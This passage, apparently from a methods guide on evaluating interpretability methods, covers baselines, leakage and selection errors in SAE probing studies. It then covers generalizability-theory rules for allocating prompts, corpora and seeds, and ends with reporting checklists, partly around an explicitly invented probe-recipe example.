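A baseline can also be too weak because it leaves two explanations tangled together. Park and colleagues proposed in 2024 that the right way to measure angles between concept directions depends on the covariance Σ of the rows of a model's output matrix. Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, expected this to help carry a concept direction from one language to another. Their method rescales the source direction, rotates it by a fitted matrix Q, and undoes the rescaling with the target language's covariance:

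v_target = Σ_target^(1/2) Qᵀ Σ_source^(−1/2) v_source

The ordinary baseline is a rotation alone. The new method could beat it because the eigenvectors of Σ, its main directions, have causal meaning, or because rescaling damps a few very large directions regardless of their meaning. To separate these explanations, Acharya and colleagues built fake covariance matrices with the real eigenvalues and random eigenvectors.

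Over 17 models and four language pairs, the real matrices beat plain rotation 50.3% of the time and the fake ones beat it 51.0% of the time (p = 0.95). The average gains in cosine were 0.0009 and 0.0010. The real method had hardly any advantage over plain rotation for the randomization to remove. If the real method had won 70% of the time, the randomized control would have been essential, because a comparison with plain rotation alone could not have shown whether the eigenvectors caused the gain.

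### Leakage

One of the 113 probing datasets asks whether a person or ChatGPT wrote a text. Kantamneni and colleagues found a single SAE feature that separated the two with an AUROC of 0.82. The feature was mostly active on periods and other punctuation. In this dataset, ChatGPT texts more often end with a period and human texts with a space. The probes read only the last token, so they could use this difference to classify the texts without detecting machine writing in general.

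Comparing the SAE probe with an ordinary probe would not have exposed this, because both could use the clue. When the team ran the ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text, it also responded most strongly to punctuation. A classifier that sees only the final character would have been a better check. Trimming every text to the same kind of ending would show how much of the 0.82 remains. The drop can be large, as it was for the caption probe in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*.

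The researchers first thought that only SAEs could reveal such flaws. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a 2025 post by the paper's two lead researchers, reports that this advantage also disappeared when Neel Nanda suggested running the ordinary probe over other text. They still found using SAEs much easier in practice, because tools for browsing features already exist. They also suspect that the ordinary probe would miss a clue that was only the second or third strongest in a dataset.

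### Selection

The same post describes a selection error that the team caught before publication. SAE probes seemed to win on some very noisy datasets, but the team had been taking the highest test score among the methods. Adding even a useless method can never lower that maximum. If two equally good probes have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.03, the higher test score will be about 0.017 too high on average. When the team chose by validation score instead, they couldn't reliably tell which method would do better on the test set, so the wins were probably luck.

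Their final design has a milder selection problem that favours the baselines. They ran the experiments at layer 20 because ordinary probes did best there. A reader of *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* objected that a concept might need only a few features at some other layer. An SAE probe would lose more from the wrong layer than an ordinary probe, which can combine many weak signals. The person who replied accepted the point in principle but expected little difference. Choosing each method's layer on validation data would settle the question.

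Selecting the test examples can create an advantage too. One SAE feature seemed to identify wrong labels in CoLA, a standard set of sentences labelled as grammatical or not. Kantamneni and colleagues took a majority vote of three language models as the correct label, and by that standard 25% of the sentences were mislabelled. On the mislabelled sentences alone, the feature did considerably better than an ordinary probe trained on the original labels.

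That subset favours any method that learned the original labels badly. A classifier that always contradicted them would score 100% on it. The feature and the ordinary probe were about equally accurate against the corrected labels on all the held-out sentences, so the feature must have done worse on the sentences whose original labels were correct. It may still be useful for finding errors, but a fair test would have to count the correct labels it wrongly flags.

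### Effects that survived

Acharya and colleagues also found that concept directions lie mostly along directions in which the rows of the output matrix vary little. They worried that their method had caused this, since subtracting the activations of paired words cancels whatever the words share. So they repeated the measurement with SAE features and the weights of trained probes. The effect had the same sign each time, and they concluded that it was real.

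Their measure is zero when a direction's squared length is spread in proportion to the eigenvalues, and negative when more of it lies along low-variance directions. Random directions are the right baseline because they also score below zero, since their squared length is spread evenly over all dimensions. On Qwen2.5-3B, random directions score −0.175, the subtracted directions −0.272 and the probe weights −0.185. Using probe weights instead of subtraction therefore removed about nine tenths of the excess over random. The effect held up better for the SAE features on Gemma-2-2B, where nearly every concept scored beyond the range of random directions. The effect seems real in some models, but its size depends heavily on how the researcher extracts the concept.

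The J-space study found a stronger effect that held up against a better baseline. Dawlah and colleagues deleted the ten most active J-lens directions from the activation at the person's own token, then asked the model who did what. They measured the share of its confidence margin that the model lost on these role questions, minus the share it lost on questions about which person matched a description. In Gemma-3-27B-IT, the difference was 0.275 (95% interval 0.262 to 0.288), and accuracy on the role questions fell from 99% to 74%. Deleting a random subspace of the same rank changed the activation by nearly the same amount, but the difference was 0.006. Three other runs, each with a different version of the lens, gave differences between 0.284 and 0.334.

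This rules out that any deletion of that size would do the same damage, but not that deleting the J-lens vectors of ten unrelated words would. The effect is also secure only in Gemma-3-27B-IT. Qwen3.6-27B showed almost none (0.014 against −0.009). Gemma-3-12B showed 0.273 against 0.101, but its two kinds of question were not equally hard, so the comparison failed a condition the researchers had set in advance. Gemma-3-27B-IT is both the larger Gemma model and the only one of the three models trained to follow instructions, and the study doesn't show which of these matters.

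## Choosing how much to sample and reporting the result

Extra prompts, corpora and training seeds all take time and compute, so a researcher has to decide which to add. The example of the ten probe recipes shows how to choose. Its variance components, in squared percentage points, were 4 for systems, 6 for system × prompt, 1 for system × corpus and 5 for the residual.

### Splitting a fixed number of runs

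Call each score of one system under one prompt with one corpus a run. With 20 runs per system, the choice of split matters a great deal:

| Prompts | Corpora | Relative error variance | Eρ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 6.30 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 4 | 1.70 | 0.70 |
| 20 | 1 | 1.55 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 2 | 1.35 | 0.75 |

To find the best split of N runs, note that the residual contributes 5/N however the researcher divides them. The rest of the error is 6/n_p + 1/n_c. Since n_c = N/n_p, this equals 6/n_p + n_p/N, which is smallest when its derivative, −6/n_p² + 1/N, is zero. That gives

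n_p = √(6N) and n_c = √(N/6)

For 20 runs, the rule gives 11.0 prompts and 1.8 corpora, so the closest whole-number split that uses all 20 runs is 10 prompts and 2 corpora. The unrounded ratio of prompts to corpora equals the ratio of the two interaction components, 6 to 1. Woodward and Joe published this rule in 1973, according to *Alternative Solutions For Optimization Problems In Generalizability Theory* (Sanders, 1991). *New roles of Lagrange multiplier method in generalizability theory* (Li, 2024) derives similar rules step by step for student ratings of teachers.

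Reaching an Eρ² of 0.80 requires an error variance of at most 1. With one corpus, the error variance exceeds 1 however many prompts are used, because the system × corpus term alone is 1. With two corpora, the error variance is 0.5 + 8.5/n_p, so the researcher needs 17 prompts, or 34 runs per system. Three corpora require 12 prompts (36 runs), and four require 10 (40 runs).

If fractions were allowed, the best design would have 14.1 prompts and 2.4 corpora. Rounding to the nearest whole numbers gives 14 × 2, which reaches a reliability of only 0.78, and rounding both up gives 15 × 3, which takes 45 runs. Sanders, Theunissen and Baas (1988), in *Minimizing the number of observations*, therefore search the whole-number designs directly. They also point out that reliability can rise while the number of observations falls. In the probe example, switching from 4 prompts and 10 corpora to 10 prompts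 and 2 corpora cuts the runs from 40 to 20 and raises reliability from 0.70 to 0.75.

### When one facet costs more

Runs rarely all cost the same. A new prompt only requires scoring the existing probes again, while a new corpus or training seed requires fitting new ones. Suppose a fit costs as much as 20 scoring runs. The original design, with five prompts and four corpora, then costs 4 × (20 + 5) = 100 units per system. The same budget allows other designs:

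| Corpora (fits) | Prompts | Cost | Eρ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 100 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 30 | 100 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 13 | 99 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 5 | 100 | 0.70 |

If the total budget is B scoring runs and each fit uses the equivalent of f scoring runs, the best number of prompts is √(6B + 5f), or about 26 here. The 6 is the system × prompt component, and the 5 is the residual component.

High compute requirements alone don't justify sampling a facet thinly. If the two interaction components were swapped, so that system × corpus was 6 and system × prompt was 1, four fits with five prompts would be the best of these designs, at 0.67. Two fits with 30 prompts would reach only 0.56. The same applies to training seeds, which can matter more than prompts for some SAE metrics.

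The cost of combining levels can matter more than the cost of the levels. Sanders considers an essay exam with a budget of $3,000, in which each question costs $40 and each rater costs $80. If having one rater mark everyone's answers to one question costs another $80, the best design has seven questions and four raters, with a reliability of 0.82. If marking is free, the budget allows 39 questions and 18 raters, with a reliability of 0.97.

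Probe studies can take fairly little compute. Noël ran the main experiments, on ten models, in about six GPU-hours on a single 17 GB consumer card. When experiments run this quickly, limited compute is a weak reason for using only one contrast prompt.

### The error in a comparison

When two systems share their prompts and corpora, the standard error of the difference between their scores is √(2σ²_δ). This is 4.9 points with one prompt and one corpus, 1.8 with 5 prompts and 4 corpora, and 1.4 with 17 prompts and 2 corpora.

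If each system has its own prompts, differences in prompt difficulty no longer cancel, so the prompt component (3) is added to the system × prompt component (6). With five prompts per system and four shared corpora, the error variance for each system is 9/5 + 1/4 + 5/20 = 2.3, and the standard error of the gap rises from 1.8 to 2.1 points. If the corpora also differ, the standard error rises to 2.3 points. With shared corpora, each system would need seven prompts of its own, instead of five shared ones, to bring the standard error back to about 1.8 points.

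Comparing a new score with one copied from another paper is usually less precise. Suppose the new score comes from the 5 × 4 design and the published one from a single prompt and corpus. Their absolute error variances are 2.55 and 16, so the standard error of the difference is √18.55, or about 4.3 points. This figure assumes that both groups used the same implementation, and it could be too low if they didn't.

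Researchers can also make the error look too small by treating every cell of the table as independent. In the 5 × 4 design, systems A and B have 20 gaps, one for each combination of prompt and corpus. The four gaps under one prompt share that prompt's effect, so they are not independent evidence about prompts. Dividing the standard deviation of all 20 gaps by √20 gives a standard error of about 1.0 point, but the correct value is 1.8. With that smaller standard error, two equally good systems would appear significantly different in about a quarter of studies.

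Picking which pair to compare after seeing the results also raises the threshold for significance. For two recipes chosen in advance, a gap of 3.6 points is significant at the 5% level. But if all ten recipes were equally good, the gap between the highest and lowest scores would average 4.0 points and would exceed 5.8 points in 5% of studies.

### Pilot studies

A researcher can estimate the variance components needed for these calculations by running a pilot, which is a small crossed version of the study. The pilot should use the same sort of systems, prompts and corpora as the planned study, since the components can differ greatly between model families.

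*The Dice Roll Method* (Żatuchin, 2026) gives a rule for studies that ask a chatbot the same question repeatedly and record which brands it recommends. If v is the variance between questions and e is the variance between runs of one question, the average over n runs has a reliability of v/(v + e/n). Reliability reaches 0.80 when n = 4e/v.

The rule works only if the pilot estimates v and e well. With 250 different questions, reliability at five runs was 0.96, and one or two runs would have been enough for 0.80. With five versions of a single question about gifts, it was 0.27, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.52. At 0.27, the rule requires about 54 runs to reach 0.80. At the upper end of the interval it requires 19, and at the lower end no number of runs would be enough. Żatuchin, whose company sells a product based on the protocol, had earlier recommended fixed numbers of runs but withdrew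 the recommendation after finding that the numbers came from synthetic data.

High reliability across many questions also doesn't guarantee that a comparison on a single question will detect a difference. In Żatuchin's simulations, five runs detected a large difference between two sets of answers only 15% to 19% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time took 15 to 25 runs.

Any uncertainty in the pilot's estimates carries over to the coefficient predicted from them. If the 5 × 4 study of ten recipes is the pilot, the 95% interval for the system component runs from about 0.8 to 17. The coefficient for the 17 × 2 design, predicted to be 0.80, could then be anywhere from 0.44 to 0.94, even if every other component were known exactly. Including more systems would narrow this range, but the number required is large. For a medical example with an expected reliability of 0.9 and three measurements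 per person, *Review of sample size determination methods for the intraclass correlation coefficient* calculates that 43, 67 or 133 people are needed, depending on how the researcher defines adequate precision. Few AI studies compare that many systems.

Planning around the error in score units is therefore safer, because that error doesn't depend on the system component. A study has about an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 2.8 standard errors. For the 17 × 2 design, that gap is 4 points. Detecting a 2-point gap with the same probability requires a standard error half as large. The smallest design that achieves this has 53 prompts and 8 corpora, or 424 runs per system, about twelve times as many.

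It also makes sense to allow for the pilot having underestimated a component. The pilot estimate of the system × corpus component was 1, but the true value could plausibly be 2.7. Then the 17 × 2 design would reach only 0.68, while 12 × 3 would reach 0.72 with only two more runs. The third corpus is probably worth including unless fitting takes a lot of compute.

### When only two or three levels are affordable

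Sometimes a researcher can use only two training seeds or three corpora. Suppose system A beats system B by 3 points with one seed and 5 points with another. The average gap is 4 points and its standard error is 1 point, but with one degree of freedom the 95% interval runs from −8.7 to 16.7. If a third seed gives a gap of 4 points, the interval shrinks to 1.5 to 6.5. Adding a third seed can therefore help more than adding many prompts. Winning under all three seeds is weak evidence by itself, since one or the other of two equally good systems will do so a quarter of the time.

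With so few levels, it is best to report the score at each level and limit the claim to those levels. For the 17 × 2 design, treating the two corpora as fixed raises the coefficient from 0.80 to 0.90. The higher figure is valid only for claims about these two corpora, and that restriction has to appear wherever the figure does, including in the abstract.

### Two published checklists

Van der Ben and colleagues wrote a checklist for automated interpretation scores, and Noël recommends three reporting practices for probes. The checklist and the practices overlap less than one might expect.

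| | van der Ben and colleagues | Noël |
|---|---|---|
| Settings | Corpus, how many examples and how chosen, number of draws, explainer model and version | Layers searched, tokens dropped, truncation, line breaks |
| Stability | At least one of ICC and top-k overlap | The score under every wrapper |
| Baseline | Not on the list | Score of an uninformative direction, with its spread |
| Threshold | ICC of at least 0.5, overlap at least twice chance | None for stability; a formula for how many wrappers a target Eρ² needs |

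Van der Ben and colleagues suggest drawing a new set of examples as the default stability check, because it needs the fewest resources of any kind of replication and often shows the most instability. But any stability measure satisfies the checklist, so a paper could pass by rewording the descriptions, which barely changes some of the scores. The checklist also omits the scorer model, which their study held constant.

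Van der Ben and colleagues' overlap threshold, twice the chance level, is too low for choosing features. For the 239 Pythia features, top-ten lists meet it by sharing an average of about 0.8 features, so a pipeline could pass even if nine of its ten best features usually changed with each draw. They do describe passing as a minimum condition rather than a guarantee.

Reporting every wrapper's score, as Noël requests, is more useful than reporting a summary, because readers can compute their own summaries. Measuring a score relative to its floor needs care. In a refit with seven models, subtracting the floor's mean and dividing by its standard deviation raised Eρ² from 0.123 to 0.484. However, two of the four Qwen2.5 models were below the floor on average, so the rescaled score was partly a reliable measure of how far their directions scored below uninformative ones.

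Neither list includes variance components with intervals or the error in score units. Official guidance is more general. NIST, the US standards agency, opened a draft of *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* for comment. According to ExecutiveGov, the draft recommends reporting confidence intervals or standard errors and keeping claims within a benchmark's scope. In a separate report on statistical models, NIST also asks evaluators to disclose the model behind their analysis and its assumptions. A best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI testing bodies, does not cover how to interpret results.

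### A completed report

The table below shows the results of the 5 × 4 study of probe recipes. The scores, baseline and settings are invented, like the rest of the example. The 95% intervals are approximate and assume normally distributed effects.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | How ten probe recipes rank on one language model, for new prompts and new samples of news text |
| Object | Recipe, 10 levels |
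| Random facets | 5 prompts, written before any scoring; 4 corpora, with no documents in common; all crossed and shared by every recipe |
| Held constant | Language model, test items, training seed; no claim beyond these |
| Components that affect the ranking | System 4 (0.8 to 17); system × prompt 6 (3.5 to 11); system × corpus 1 (0.2 to 2.7); residual 5 (3.9 to 6.7) |
| Other components | Prompt 3 (0.6 to 30); corpus 1 (0.2 to 16); prompt × corpus 0 (0 to 0.9) |
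| Reliability | Eρ² = 0.70 (0.27 to 0.91) for the average over 5 prompts and 4 corpora |
| Error in score units | Standard error of a gap 1.8 points (1.5 to 2.4) |
| Results | Recipe A 78.2%, recipe B 77.1%, lowest recipe 70.6%; A is better than the lowest, but A and B are too close to rank |
| Baseline | Random directions matched to the within-class covariance, 200 draws, each run through the same 20 conditions: mean 66.0%, standard deviation 2.5, 95th percentile 70.2% |
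| Pipeline | Model version; layer chosen by cross-validation on training data, for baseline draws too; activations averaged over tokens, without blank ones; no truncation; Unix line breaks; components estimated by ANOVA, none negative |
| Released | All 200 accuracies labelled by recipe, prompt and corpus; baseline scores for every condition; prompt texts, document lists and code |

The main reason to report both the error in score units and Eρ² is that the error has a much narrower interval. Readers can use the released accuracies to recompute everything under another choice, such as treating the prompts as fixed.

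If the claim were about accuracy itself, the report would give Φ (0.61) and the standard error of one recipe's score (1.6 points). If the cutoff for using a recipe were 75%, a recipe with a long-run accuracy of 77% would score below the cutoff in about one study in ten with this design, and in nearly one in three with a single prompt and corpus. The R package described in aiEvalR's *The Generalizability-Theory Core* computes both coefficients and can estimate how often repeated measurements agree on a pass or fail. Its worked example treats the task as the object of measurement and the model as a facet, so anyone ranking models has to make the model the object instead.

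### Signs of an unreliable report

Some problems are visible without rerunning anything:

- The error bars come only from test items or repeated runs, but the conclusion extends to other prompts or corpora.
- The paper averages "over five seeds" without explaining what the seed changed.
- It gives a reliability coefficient but no error in score units, or the systems range from very weak to very strong when the claim is about the best two.
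- The competing score comes from another paper, with different prompts or an unknown implementation.
- The method had a choice of layers, prompts or settings, while the baseline had one attempt.
- The only baseline is chance, or a single random draw.
- Systems or features disappear from the analysis without a count. On Apertus, requiring ten active examples per feature removed about half of the features in van der Ben and colleagues' corpus experiment.
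- The researchers chose a threshold after seeing the result. Noël discloses having done this in one analysis, where a new cutoff reversed the verdict although the underlying numbers had not changed, and went back to a measure judged by its original threshold.
- The paper gives only averages, so nobody can check whether the ranking changes from one prompt or corpus to the next.
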